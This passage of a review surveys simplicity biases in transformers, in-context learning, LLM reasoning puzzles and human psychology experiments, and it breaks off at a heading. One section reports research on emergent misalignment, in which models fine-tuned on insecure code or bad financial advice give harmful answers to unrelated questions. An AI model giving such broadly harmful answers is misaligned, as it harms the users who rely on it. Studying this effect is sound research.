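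*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes the pattern to the way a transformer combines its inputs. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from all the positions. If there are 100 inputs with equal weights, flipping one from −1 to +1 moves the average by only 0.02. To compute parity, the network has to reverse its answer completely every time the average changes by this small amount, whereas to copy the first bit it only has to put nearly all the weight on that bit.

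Layer normalisation can supply the magnification, because it divides a set of values by their spread. If the spread is 0.01, small differences grow a hundredfold. Hahn and Rofin call this growth factor the blowup and prove that, for inputs of length n,

C × (average of blowup²) ≥ AS(f) / √(n log n) − H/n

AS(f) is the average sensitivity, H is the number of attention units per layer, and C increases with the size of the weights. For parity, AS(f) is n, so the right-hand side grows roughly as the square root of n. Either the weights or the blowup must therefore grow as inputs get longer. The right-hand side doesn't grow for a function that returns the first bit, or even for the majority rule.

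Magnification also amplifies errors in the weights. Suppose the outputs are −1 and +1 and the network is much wider than it is deep. Hahn and Rofin prove that for very long inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights changes the output by a mean squared amount of at least about AS(f)/n, the function's average sensitivity divided by the input length. For parity this is 1, as large an error as answering 0 every time. Weights that compute parity are therefore isolated points surrounded by weights that compute much less sensitive functions. Randomly drawn weights rarely land on such points, and gradient descent has trouble finding them.

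Hahn and Rofin's experiments matched the theory. They trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, and the solutions for parity became more fragile as the inputs got longer. For the other functions they tried, fragility was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. They also trained transformers on part of a random table with ten inputs and used them to fill in the rest. The completed tables were less sensitive than the originals, and new transformers trained on them reached flatter solutions, meaning that small changes to the weights disturbed them less.

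If the model can write down intermediate results, most of the difficulty disappears. It can record the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays low however long the string is. In Hahn and Rofin's tests, such solutions remained stable at lengths of around 300. What counts as simple for a language model therefore depends on whether it has to answer in a single pass or can work step by step in writing.

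The theorems concern very long inputs and transformers that process the whole input in both directions. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limits apply to GPT models, where each position uses information only from earlier ones. They also don't claim that low sensitivity is always an advantage, since that depends on the data.

### Simple hypotheses in the prompt

Language models can learn a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The examples then serve as the training set, and they may again fit more than one rule.

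Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, created this situation with Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of the symbols just before it. That number is one in an order-1 chain and three in an order-3 chain. Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the first two of those three symbols make no difference. The researchers trained a transformer on an equal mix of both kinds and then gave it new sequences. It predicted from the last symbol alone for order-1 sequences and from the last three for order-3 sequences.

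A second version used equations in which the answer was a weighted sum of either all the features or only the first half of them. When the number of examples was between half the number of features and the full number, both kinds of equation could fit the examples perfectly but give different answers to the next question. The transformer's answers were closer to those of the equation with half the features.

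Deora and colleagues explain this with the Bayesian Occam factor, the penalty for flexibility. For a sequence X of T symbols from an alphabet of V, the log-probability under order-s chains is approximately

log p(X | s) ≈ (best fit of any order-s chain) − [V^s × (V − 1) / 2] × log T

With three symbols, the penalty is 3 log T for order 1 and 27 log T for order 3. If the sequence has order 1, the extra flexibility of order 3 hardly improves the fit, so the simpler family scores better. If the sequence has order 3, the improvement in fit grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds the extra penalty, which grows only in proportion to log T.

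An ideal learner would respond the same way to that mix of training tasks, and the preference disappeared without the mix. Transformers trained only on order-2 or order-3 chains did not switch to the simpler statistics when given an order-1 sequence. A model trained on orders 1 and 3 used order-3 statistics even for order-4 sequences. The preference for simplicity in these experiments therefore came from the training data. In the same way, researchers have given networks human-like priors by choosing the tasks they learn from.

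Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which had been trained on ordinary text rather than on their tasks. Each prompt listed strings of five to seven bits with labels that fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits". When GPT-4 then had to label a string on which the two rules disagreed, it usually copied the first bit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers matched that rule more often. But the test used only one pair of rules and 50 prompts per setting, and GPT-4 may have favored the first bit because its position is conspicuous, not only because the rule is simple.

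*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) connects this behaviour with compression through prequential coding, the method Marty and colleagues used to estimate the length of a rule. In this method, a learner predicts each item from the earlier ones, and the code length of the data is the total number of bits needed to encode the items using those predictions.

A language model's training objective is the same kind of sum, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Training therefore rewards a model for learning quickly from what it has just read. Rules that it can learn from few examples give short codes, so training should produce some form of Occam's razor in context.

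The argument doesn't explain why the rules that a model learns quickly should be simple by an outside standard, which was also a limitation of Marty and colleagues' estimate. Full prequential coding must also include a description of the learner in the total code length. For a model with billions of weights, that description is enormous, and the argument works only if a great many tasks share it.

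### Whether a general bad habit is simpler than a narrow one

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned a safety-trained model on computer code with security holes, it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad financial advice has a similar effect, and as in the lamp table, more than one rule fits the examples. "Give harmful advice" and "give harmful advice about money" fit equally well, but the second needs an extra condition.

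*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. In such comparisons, efficiency usually means how much a weight change of a given size lowers the training error, and stability means how well a solution survives small disturbances to the weights. A stable solution is easy to find because it takes up a large volume of weight settings, but this is not independent evidence that the rule has a short description.

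Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on risky financial advice with 29 different learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on other questions at a similar or lower training error. The researchers acknowledge that all the runs may have ended at the same solution, so the test shows that the narrow solution is hard to reach by accident, not that it is worse.

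There is also some doubt about how general the general solution is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took 822 questions that people had put to chatbots and measured how close each lay to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal values. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. (They averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 questions, which tends to raise such correlations.)

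The gradual decline with distance looks more like a bias towards smooth functions, which give similar answers to similar inputs, than a rule to "be harmful". If fine-tuning had installed that rule, distance should have mattered little. Format also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as programming tasks, or programming tasks as requests for advice, without changing the content, the rate of harmful answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average. They also compared the internal changes that go with harmful answers. In one model, the changes produced by medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 out of 1), but those produced by medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

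*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length. Earlier training can also change how broadly a new behavior spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), fine-tuning a model on one task without standing instructions made later fine-tuning under particular instructions carry over more broadly.

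Narrow training often has broad effects, and narrow solutions seem hard to find. It's less clear that the broad solution is one simple rule.

### Puzzles with a simplest answer

In the experiments so far, researchers inferred a preference from models' probabilities and predictions. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) asked models to state explanations. Their puzzles use invented categories so that models can't rely on facts they remember. In one of the easier puzzles, roughly, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist. All three are rainy, and the model has to explain why.

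The intended answer is that dalpists are rainy. But "rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy, and Jerry is rainy" accounts for the observations just as well.

A program generates each puzzle by building a tree of categories and attaching properties and members to each category. It hides some of the facts, which become the intended explanation, and then produces observations that follow from them. A hidden fact can be a property of a category, the category a person belongs to, or a link between two categories. GPT-4o then rewrites the puzzle in more natural English. The height of the tree sets the difficulty. Puzzles with several hidden facts average 9 stated facts and 3 hidden ones at height 1, and about 47 stated facts and 6.6 hidden ones at height 4.

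Sun and Saparov scored the answers in three ways. An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation and strongly correct if it matches the hidden facts exactly. The quality score measures parsimony:

quality = (average number of times the answer's hypotheses are used) / (average number of times the intended hypotheses are used)

The quality score is zero if the answer leaves anything unexplained. In the example, "dalpists are rainy" is used three times, once for each person. The alternative uses each of its three hypotheses only once, so its quality is 1/3. The score is higher when each hypothesis is used more often, which is only one kind of simplicity. It does not measure how long or natural a hypothesis is.

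They tested seven models: GPT-5.4, o3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama3-70B, Gemma3-27B and a version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With one hidden fact and a tree of height 1, every model was more than 80 per cent accurate by either standard. Accuracy fell as the trees grew. At height 4, Gemma3-27B gave weakly correct answers about half the time when the hidden fact was which category someone belonged to, but only about 10 per cent of the time when it was a link between categories.

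With several hidden facts, accuracy fell from above 80 per cent at height 1 to below 50 per cent at height 2 for every model except GPT-4o. At height 4, all the models still explained everything at least 20 per cent of the time, but very rarely found the intended explanation. Part of this decline occurs because the scoring requires every hidden fact to be right. A model that found each fact 90 per cent of the time would get all of them right 73 per cent of the time with three facts and 50 per cent with 6.6. The gap between weak and strong accuracy is better evidence about simplicity, because it counts answers that explain everything uneconomically.

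The strongest models also had that gap. GPT-5.4 and o3 had nearly perfect weak accuracy on the easier puzzles, but their strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the trees grew. Both beat Llama3-70B throughout, which Sun and Saparov count as a moderate benefit of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method that rewards a model when a program can confirm its answer. But the models also differ in size, data and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training.

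Adding eight solved puzzles to the prompt improved strong accuracy and quality at heights 3 and 4 when the examples had the same height as the test puzzle. Examples of height 1 made no significant difference. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, on similar puzzles raised its strong accuracy by 11.0 per cent at height 1 but only 1.5 per cent at height 4.

Some of the errors had little to do with simplicity. Models sometimes reversed a link, turning "all cats are mammals" into "all mammals are cats", or mentioned categories that weren't in the puzzle. Other answers lacked parsimony because they added a redundant hypothesis about a subcategory when the general one was already there, or just repeated an observation as its own explanation.

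Sun and Saparov conclude that the models do not reach human-level parsimony, but they didn't give people the same puzzles to solve. Their human study tested the quality score instead. Three annotators chose the best of three candidate explanations for each of 100 puzzles, and the highest-scoring explanation matched the majority's choice 79 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a rule based on length. The instructions told the annotators to prefer concise explanations, so their choices don't show what people prefer without that instruction. The models' sample prompts asked only for hypotheses that explain all the observations and didn't mention simplicity.

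Writing an explanation is also a different task from judging one. A model might fail to generate "dalpists are rainy" but still rate it above the alternative when given both. Psychologists often test people by giving them rival explanations to judge, but comparable tests of recent language models seem scarce.

### Why a simple function can give complicated explanations

A network biased towards simple functions can still write uneconomical explanations, because the bias applies to the rule that turns prompts into text, and an explanation is only one output of that rule. Copying the observations back is about the simplest rule there is, and it gives the least economical explanation possible. Identifying the category that Amy, Pamela and Jerry have in common takes more computation, since the model has to trace each person up the tree and find where the paths meet. A bias towards functions that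 are easy to compute could therefore make explanations worse.

Training data also matter, because people write both elaborate and simple explanations. If the text in some field were full of conspiracy theories, the simplest function that predicted it well would produce conspiracy theories. A model could also learn from its text to offer simple explanations, however complex the function that produces them.

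Even on a single task, a model's answers may not match its stated reasons for them. In Deora and colleagues' test, GPT-4's predictions fitted the rule "copy the first bit", but the researchers did not ask it to state the rule. Its answer might have been that rule, the majority rule, or another that fitted the examples.

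## How far people prefer simple explanations

When Sun and Saparov conclude that language models fall short of human parsimony, they assume that people are parsimonious. Psychologists have tested this assumption by measuring how easily people learn different categories, watching how they group objects or continue patterns, and asking them to choose between explanations. They often find a preference for simplicity. But people sometimes prefer the more complicated explanation, and the measure of simplicity that best predicts their behaviour differs from task to task.

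### Six types of category

In a classic study of category learning published in 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had people learn which four of eight objects belonged to a category. The objects had three features with two possible values each. There are 70 ways to pick four objects out of eight, but many differ only in which feature has which role, or in which value of a feature counts as "on". Ignoring those differences leaves six types. Each category is equivalent to a lamp with three switches that is on for four of the eight switch settings, so the six types include the one-switch rule, majority, the one-switch rule with two exceptions, and parity.

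People learned type I most easily and type II next. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and type VI was the hardest.

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that how hard a category is to learn depends on the length of its shortest logical formula. Length is again the number of literals, but these formulas can use brackets, so "(a and b) or (a and c)" shortens to "a and (b or c)".

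| Type | Equivalent lamp | Human difficulty | Literals in Feldman's formula | Literals in shortest formula | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Follows the first switch | Easiest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | On when the first two switches match | Second | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | Follows the first or second switch, depending on the third | Middle | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| IV | On when at least two switches are up | Middle | 6 | 5 | 1.5 |
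| V | Follows the first switch, with two exceptions | Middle | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| VI | Parity | Hardest | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Feldman's formula lengths match the human order of difficulty exactly. However, Feldman used approximate methods to find the formulas, and *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Vigo, 2006) showed that some of the types have shorter ones. For example, "(a and not c) or (b and c)" describes type III with four literals. If difficulty depended on the length of the shortest formula, type III would be as easy as type II, but people find it harder.

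Changing the set of basic operations doesn't help. If "exclusive or" counts as a basic operation, type II needs only two literals, which fits the human results, but parity then needs only three, fewer than type III or IV. Average sensitivity also gives the wrong order, because type II scores higher than types III and IV. People may find type II easy because they can ignore the third feature completely, but having a feature that can be ignored doesn't guarantee a low average sensitivity.

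Feldman tested his proposal on 41 types of category, not just these six. Each type had three or four features and between two and four objects in the smaller group. The objects were pictures of imaginary amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. A participant saw all the members and non-members of a category on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified every amoeba from memory. Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer, which supports his proposal.

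People also did better when the smaller group was the one labelled as members. This may explain the older finding that people learn "and" categories more easily than "or" categories. Two features give four kinds of object. "Large and round" and "large or round" have equally long formulas, but the "and" category contains one of the four kinds and the "or" category contains three. Formula length and labelling together explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

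Feldman found that people learn and remember simple categories more easily. That makes a bias towards simple rules likely, but it isn't direct evidence of one, because participants saw every object and never had to choose between rules that fitted the same incomplete data.

The categories were also built from a few yes-or-no features. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important within that restricted domain and asked how far it would generalise. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, later tested people on two-dimensional categories, some highly irregular, and found that description length accounted well for their performance.

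### Patterns and groups

Sorting unfamiliar objects into groups is closer to the lamp problem, because many groupings are possible and nobody tells people which one is right. Pothos and Chater (2002), in *A simplicity principle in unsupervised human categorization*, argue that people choose the grouping that gives the shortest description of what they see. Chater and Vitányi (2003) proposed more broadly that simplicity may be an organising principle for the whole of cognitive science.

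The principle uses the same two-part sum as minimum description length. Pothos and Chater give the example of the sequence "ababababab", which can be read as "ab" five times, or as an "a", then "baba" twice, then a "b". Both readings are correct, but the first is shorter.

In their model of grouping, the data are comparisons of similarity, such as whether an apple is more like a pear than a banana is like a boat. Groups can shorten the description of these data. For example, four objects form six pairs, and there are 15 ways to compare one pair with another. Each result takes one bit to record, so the full list takes 15 bits. Dividing the objects into two groups of two implies that each of the two pairs within a group is more alike than any of the four pairs across groups. That settles eight comparisons and leaves seven to record. Stating which of the 15 possible groupings applies takes about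 four bits, so the total falls from 15 bits to 11. Any comparison that the grouping gets wrong has to be listed as an exception.

Pothos and Chater report that people's spontaneous groupings agreed with their model's predictions in four experiments, without the number of groups being set in advance. The model uses how similar people find the objects, but leaves out what people know about them. Pothos and Chater used abstract shapes to keep such knowledge out of the experiments. Outside the laboratory, such knowledge can matter more than appearance. In research they cite, young children told that a person has some property, such as a spleen, were more willing to extend it to a worm than to a toy monkey, even though the monkey looks much more like a person.

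Results like these are also hard to interpret because a preference for simplicity can look like a preference for probability. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz held that perception settles on the most probable interpretation rather than the simplest. Chater showed in 1996 that the two principles are equivalent under very general assumptions, because a short code can always be interpreted as a high probability. To separate the two preferences, researchers need a task in which the simpler answer is less likely.

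### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked participants to play a doctor on the planet Zorg and choose the most satisfying explanation for an alien's symptoms. The alien, Treda, has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots.

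Ninety-six per cent of participants chose the single disease when they had no information about how common the diseases were. That doesn't show a preference for simplicity, since one disease is more probable than two if all three are equally rare. In the next experiment, 144 students also read how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 268 and 280 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, about 100 aliens have both of the common ones, so the two-disease explanation is twice as probable as the single disease.

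A third experiment replaced the written numbers with a series of pictures of aliens who did or didn't have each disease. The table shows how many participants chose the single disease.

| Probability of one disease : two diseases | Written numbers | Aliens shown on screen |
|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9:10 | 89% | 59% |
| 2:3 | 61% | not tested |
| 1:2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1:10 | 39% | 41% |

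Participants took the frequencies into account, but more than a third still preferred the single disease when it was ten times less likely. For participants given the frequencies as written numbers, Lombrozo estimates a prior that favours the simpler explanation by about 4 to 1, or 79 per cent. With this prior, the single disease is still twice as likely when the frequencies favour two diseases by 2 to 1. If people choose each explanation as often as they think it is true, 67 per cent should then choose the single disease, and 67 per cent did. The estimated prior was lower, at 68 per cent, for participants who saw the aliens on screen.

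Each participant made only one choice, so these figures describe the group. A prior of 79 per cent could mean that everyone leaned moderately towards simplicity, or that some people would always choose one disease while others would work out the probabilities.

The preference also affected memory. In the third experiment, the single disease was present in about 7 per cent of the aliens. When the odds were 2 to 1 against the single-disease explanation, participants who chose it anyway estimated the disease's frequency at 19 per cent on average, compared with 8 per cent for those who chose two diseases. The first group's estimates for the other diseases were not distorted in this way.

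Lombrozo's last experiment suggests that much of the preference depends on not knowing the probability of having both diseases. At odds of 2 to 3, the share of participants choosing the single disease fell from 61 per cent to 17 per cent when they were also told how many aliens had each pair of diseases. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one lowered the share less, to 46 per cent. In that version, participants who chose the single disease were more likely to get a separate problem about joint probabilities wrong.

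### The same preference in young children

Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2012), in *Occam's Rattle*, adapted the task for children of about four to six. A blue chip turned on both a toy's light and its fan, a red chip only the light, and a green chip only the fan. The experimenter pretended to knock over a bag of chips by accident, so that one or two seemed to fall into the toy, and the light and fan both came on. The child then had to say what had fallen in.

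The researchers calculated that the one-chip and two-chip explanations were equally probable when the bag held one blue chip, three red and three green. Of 16 children, eight said a blue chip, one said a red and a green, and seven gave other answers, such as a blue and a red. With 18 red and 18 green chips, the two-chip explanation was six times as probable as the one-chip explanation. In that case, five children said a blue chip and ten said a red and a green. A second experiment, in which a mechanical claw picked up the chips, gave similar results.

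Adults showed no such preference. Even in the supposedly equal condition, ten of 16 answered a red and a green chip. The calculation behind that condition counts every outcome that includes the blue chip, such as blue with red. A blue chip on its own was a third as probable as a red and a green together, so adults who took the question literally had good reason to choose two chips. The children's preference for a single blue chip was also stronger than one would infer from the label "1:1".

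Bonawitz and Lombrozo suggest that adults could judge the probabilities in this task and so did not need simplicity as a guide. But the children's preference was not very stable. In the second experiment, each child did the task twice with different numbers of chips, and more than half repeated their first answer.

### Causes that need no further explanation

All these experiments measure simplicity by the number of causes. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) tested whether people count every cause in an explanation or only its root causes, the ones it leaves unexplained.

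In one of their scenarios, an alien has symptoms that appear only when Tritchet's disease and Morad's disease are both present. The alien could have caught the two independently, or a third disease, Hummel's, could have caused both. The explanation with Hummel's disease has three causes but only one root, while the other has two causes, both of them roots. Most people (83 per cent) chose the explanation with Hummel's disease, although they should have chosen the other if they were counting causes.

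In another scenario, only Tritchet's disease directly causes the symptoms, and Hummel's disease is one possible cause of Tritchet's. Both explanations now have one root cause, but one includes an extra disease. Participants split almost evenly, with 44 per cent choosing the explanation with the extra disease. The experiment was small, since only 36 of the 68 people recruited passed the comprehension checks.

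A larger experiment with 291 participants ruled out the possibility that people had merely assumed the three diseases were likely to occur together. Before choosing an explanation, participants saw 120 aliens, each marked with the diseases it had. Their choices followed the disease frequencies when both explanations had one root, but when the explanations differed in their number of roots, people favoured the one-root explanation more than the frequencies justified, as if they had given it a prior probability of 69 per cent.

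Counting root causes is somewhat like measuring description length, because once an explanation says that Hummel's disease is present and caused the other two, mentioning those two adds almost no information. Very few participants seem to have been aware of following such a rule. In the first experiment, only 11 per cent mentioned simplicity when they explained their choice.

### When people prefer more causes

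When people rated real explanations, however, they tended to give more complex ones higher ratings for quality, as the Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations* reports. Zemla, Sloman, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado took questions and answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum. The questions included why university tuition in the United States has become more expensive and why doctors sometimes catch Ebola from patients. People rated the quality of each answer and 20 other properties. Real answers differ in many ways besides complexity, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, which the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes. Participants read one causal mechanism, or another, or both together, and they preferred the explanation with both.

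These results contradict Lombrozo's less directly than they seem to. On Zorg, the single disease fully explains both symptoms, so adding a second disease would explain nothing more. The rise in tuition fees probably has several causes, and an answer that names two explains more of it than an answer that names one, so Occam's razor doesn't favour the shorter answer.

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, build a theory on this difference. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations are

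prior odds × (probability of the data under the first / probability of the data under the second)

Suppose an aeroplane crashed because either its landing system failed or both its wings and its engine did. If each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and they are independent, the prior odds favour the landing system by 1,000 to 1. Suppose also that witnesses saw black smoke coming from the engine before the crash. If a crash with smoke is certain when the wings and engine fail, but has a probability of only 1 in 10,000 when the landing system fails, the odds for the landing system become 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10, or 10 to 1 in favour of the double failure.

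People rarely know these probabilities. Johnson and colleagues propose that they instead use two rules of thumb, treating simplicity as a sign of a high prior probability and complexity as a sign of a good fit. Their first study found direct evidence of both. Earlier work on curve fitting also supports the second rule. People choosing a curve for a set of points tended to pick one that was too complicated, and they believed more complicated curves passed closer to the points even when the fit was the same.

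If people use both rules, their preference for simplicity should depend on how uncertain the fit is. On Zorg, each disease always causes its symptoms, so one disease and two both fit perfectly, and only the prior matters. When diseases cause symptoms only sometimes, two diseases may seem to make the symptoms more likely than one does. As the theory predicts, Johnson and colleagues found a weaker preference for simplicity when causes were unreliable. They also found that the preference was weaker when people explained social events than when they explained physical events, which they attribute to a belief that social events have more causes.

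*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, likewise found that the preference depends on how the causes are arranged. People most strongly preferred a single cause when the alternative was two causes that each explained a separate effect, as on Zorg. The preference was modest when the two causes would have to act together to produce a single effect, and it was reversed in a third arrangement. In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer propose instead that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains, so the same preference would lead them to choose simple explanations for simple events and complex explanations for complex ones.

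### What people minimise

Formula length, the description of similarities and the number of root causes are quite different possible measures of simplicity. Another is flexibility, which researchers have tested on both people and networks using clouds of dots. Several of these measures are also hard to calculate. There is no known quick way to find the shortest formula for a large category, so people who minimised formula length exactly would have to solve a very difficult problem every time they learned such a category.

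*Simplicity guides the discovery and use of compositionality* (Rubino, Dayan and Wu, 2026) suggests that people use a measure of simplicity that takes less computation. Participants had to find a hidden 32-step path through a maze, choosing left, right or up at each step and losing a life for each mistake. In the first two experiments, each path combined two different four-move blocks, A and B, in an eight-block sequence such as ABABABAB.

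Their measure, fragment simplicity, is the number of repetitions and mirror symmetries in all stretches of two or more consecutive symbols, including the whole sequence. If the path so far is AABAB, adding A gives a score of 7 and adding B gives 6. Someone who prefers simplicity will therefore guess A, which continues the alternation. People can notice such fragments without finding the shortest description of the whole sequence.

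Rubino and colleagues compared this measure with four others to see which best predicted where people would choose correctly. The others were entropy, a relative of Lempel-Ziv compression, the number of changes along the sequence, and the length of the shortest expression in a "language of thought", a hypothetical mental language with a fixed vocabulary and grammar.

| Experiment | People | What they knew | Paths | Best predictor of accuracy |
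|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | The blocks | Two repeated blocks | Fragment simplicity of the order of blocks |
| 2 | 59 | Nothing about blocks | Two repeated blocks | Fragment simplicity of the moves |
| 3 | 60 | Nothing about blocks | Random, with similar move statistics | Fragment simplicity of the moves |

The third experiment is the best evidence that people had a bias towards simplicity before they began the task, because its paths contained no blocks to discover. People still favoured moves that made the path up to that point simpler, even though this neither helped nor harmed their accuracy.

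In half the rounds of the first experiment, participants had only 20 seconds to reach the end. Accuracy fell from 74 to 69 per cent, and people used the blocks they had learned less. But when they chose between blocks, they favoured the simpler continuation just as strongly as without a time limit.

The advantage of fragment simplicity over the other measures was statistically clear, but no measure explained much of people's accuracy. In the first experiment, a typical increase in fragment simplicity raised the odds of a correct move by about 10 per cent. The result may also depend on the task, because people had to predict each new path after seeing only part of it. Earlier studies that supported the shortest-expression measure showed people the same sequence many times, which gave them more chance to find a compact description of the whole sequence.

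### Where the preference could come from

Lombrozo describes the preference as a prior, which fits how it yields to evidence but doesn't explain why people have it. This description also makes the preference look more reasonable than it was on Zorg. The frequencies of the diseases already determined how probable each explanation was beforehand, so an ideal reasoner would not add a bonus for simplicity. Lombrozo calculated the odds by assuming that the diseases were independent, so making the same assumption did not lead people astray. Expecting one disease to protect against another could have misled them, but when Lombrozo asked 20 other students whether having one disease made a second more or less likely, their answers split evenly.

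People could prefer simple explanations because their memory and computation are limited, even if they don't believe the world is simple. When Lombrozo asked adults for the most likely explanation, those who made mistakes with joint probabilities chose the single disease more often. In the mazes, people chose between blocks faster when the continuation was simpler. However, the 20-second limit didn't strengthen the preference, as it should have if people turned to simplicity only when they lacked time to think. Bonawitz and Lombrozo also doubt that limited capacity explains their results, because most children gave the two-chip explanation when it was much more likely. A more plausible version of the limited-capacity explanation is that people use simplicity as a guide because it takes little effort, whether or not they are short of time.

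Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that preferring explanations with fewer root causes is useful because a root cause that produces several effects gives people less to remember and tell others, and helps them predict what will happen and decide where to intervene. They found that this preference was stronger when the root cause was more reliably linked to its effects, which is when knowing about it is most useful.

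People could also learn the preference from experience, because simple explanations are often right. Most diseases are rare, for example, so one disease is usually more likely than two. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) describe how people might apply that assumption when they are unsure of the probabilities. The weaker preference for simple explanations of social events fits this account. In the maze experiment, people who happened to get simpler paths in the first half favoured simplicity more in the second half, which also fits.

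Within each random maze, people relied less on simplicity as they went on, but they started the next maze expecting a simple path again, and the bias had not faded after 20 mazes. Either a lifetime of experience with regular patterns or an innate bias could explain why so little changed in ten minutes. The toy experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because even the youngest children in it were almost four.

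## People and networks tested on the same tasks

Researchers usually test people and networks on different tasks and with different measures of simplicity, which makes it hard to tell whether their biases are alike. A few have therefore given both the same task. The two most direct comparisons appear to conflict. In one, people kept a preference for simplicity that networks trained for the same goal lacked. In the other, small networks went through much the same stages as people, starting with a rule that was too simple.

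### Which shape produced the dots

In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, a reviewed preprint in the journal eLife, Piasini and colleagues showed people two shapes, one above the other, and ten dots scattered at random around a hidden point on one of the shapes. Participants had to decide which shape the hidden point was on. The instructions compared the dots to seeds from a flower in one of two flower beds. One version of the task used a point and a line segment as the two shapes, as in the earlier calculation of the Bayesian Occam factor.

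As in that calculation, an ideal observer averages over every position the hidden point could have on a shape. For a shape M and dots X, the result is approximately

log p(X | M) ≈ (best fit of any position) − (d/2) log(N/2π) − log V − R − B

where N is the number of dots. The four penalties are:

- **Dimensionality.** The number d is 0 for a point and 1 for a line.
- **Volume.** V counts the distinguishable positions on the shape. Here it is just the length of the line, measured in units of the dots' spread.
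- **Robustness.** R is lower for a shape that curves around the dots, because many of its positions then fit nearly as well as the best one.
- **Boundary.** B applies when the best position is at the end of a line, where good alternatives exist on only one side. Piasini and colleagues derived this term themselves.

The researchers designed a pair of shapes to test each penalty and assigned about 50 people to each pair, 202 in all. Each person made 500 choices. The researchers then estimated sensitivity to each penalty, which is how strongly it affected the choices relative to the dots' distance from the shapes. A sensitivity of 1 matches the ideal observer, and 0 means the person simply chose the nearer shape.

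In a second experiment, 201 new participants saw the same pictures but had to choose the shape closest to the centre of the cloud. This gave them no reason to prefer simple shapes, so the correct sensitivity was 0 throughout.

| Penalty | Shapes | People asked for the source | People asked for the nearest shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | A point and a line | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Boundary | A horizontal and a vertical line of equal length | 1.12 | 0.89 |
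| Volume | Lines of length 1 and 3 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Robustness | Two equally long curves, bent differently | 2.21 | 2.27 |

People favoured the simpler shape in both experiments. They probably did not learn this preference during the task, because feedback came only once every 100 choices, and someone who ignored the penalties would have made only about five more errors in 500 choices than the ideal observer.

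Surprisingly, people were more sensitive to dimensionality than the formula justifies, and less sensitive to volume. When a point and a line of length 1 fit ten dots equally well, the formula's dimensionality penalty favours the point by only about 1.26 to 1. Its volume penalty favours a line of length 1 over a line of length 3 by 3 to 1. Sensitivity acts as an exponent on these odds, so relative to the weight they gave to distance, people behaved as if the odds were about 3 to 1 for the point and 1.3 to 1 for the shorter line.

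Piasini and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to penalties that are easy to work out. It is easy to see that a point has fewer dimensions than a line, whereas computing volume generally means adding up all the possibilities. But volume in this task is just length, which is also easy to see, so the suggestion doesn't fully explain the low figure for volume. The high figure for dimensionality may partly reflect difficulty with that version of the task, because people with extreme values also tended to make less use of distance. Accuracy was lower among people whose sensitivity was further from 1, especially for dimensionality and robustness.

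In simulations of the point and the line, averaging over the possible positions on each shape produced the preference for simplicity. Errors in seeing the dots' positions shifted choices towards the line, and random guessing didn't shift them either way, so neither can explain the preference. Piasini and colleagues think that people average this way even when asked for the nearest shape, because they aren't sure which position on each shape is nearest.

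### Networks that learned either policy

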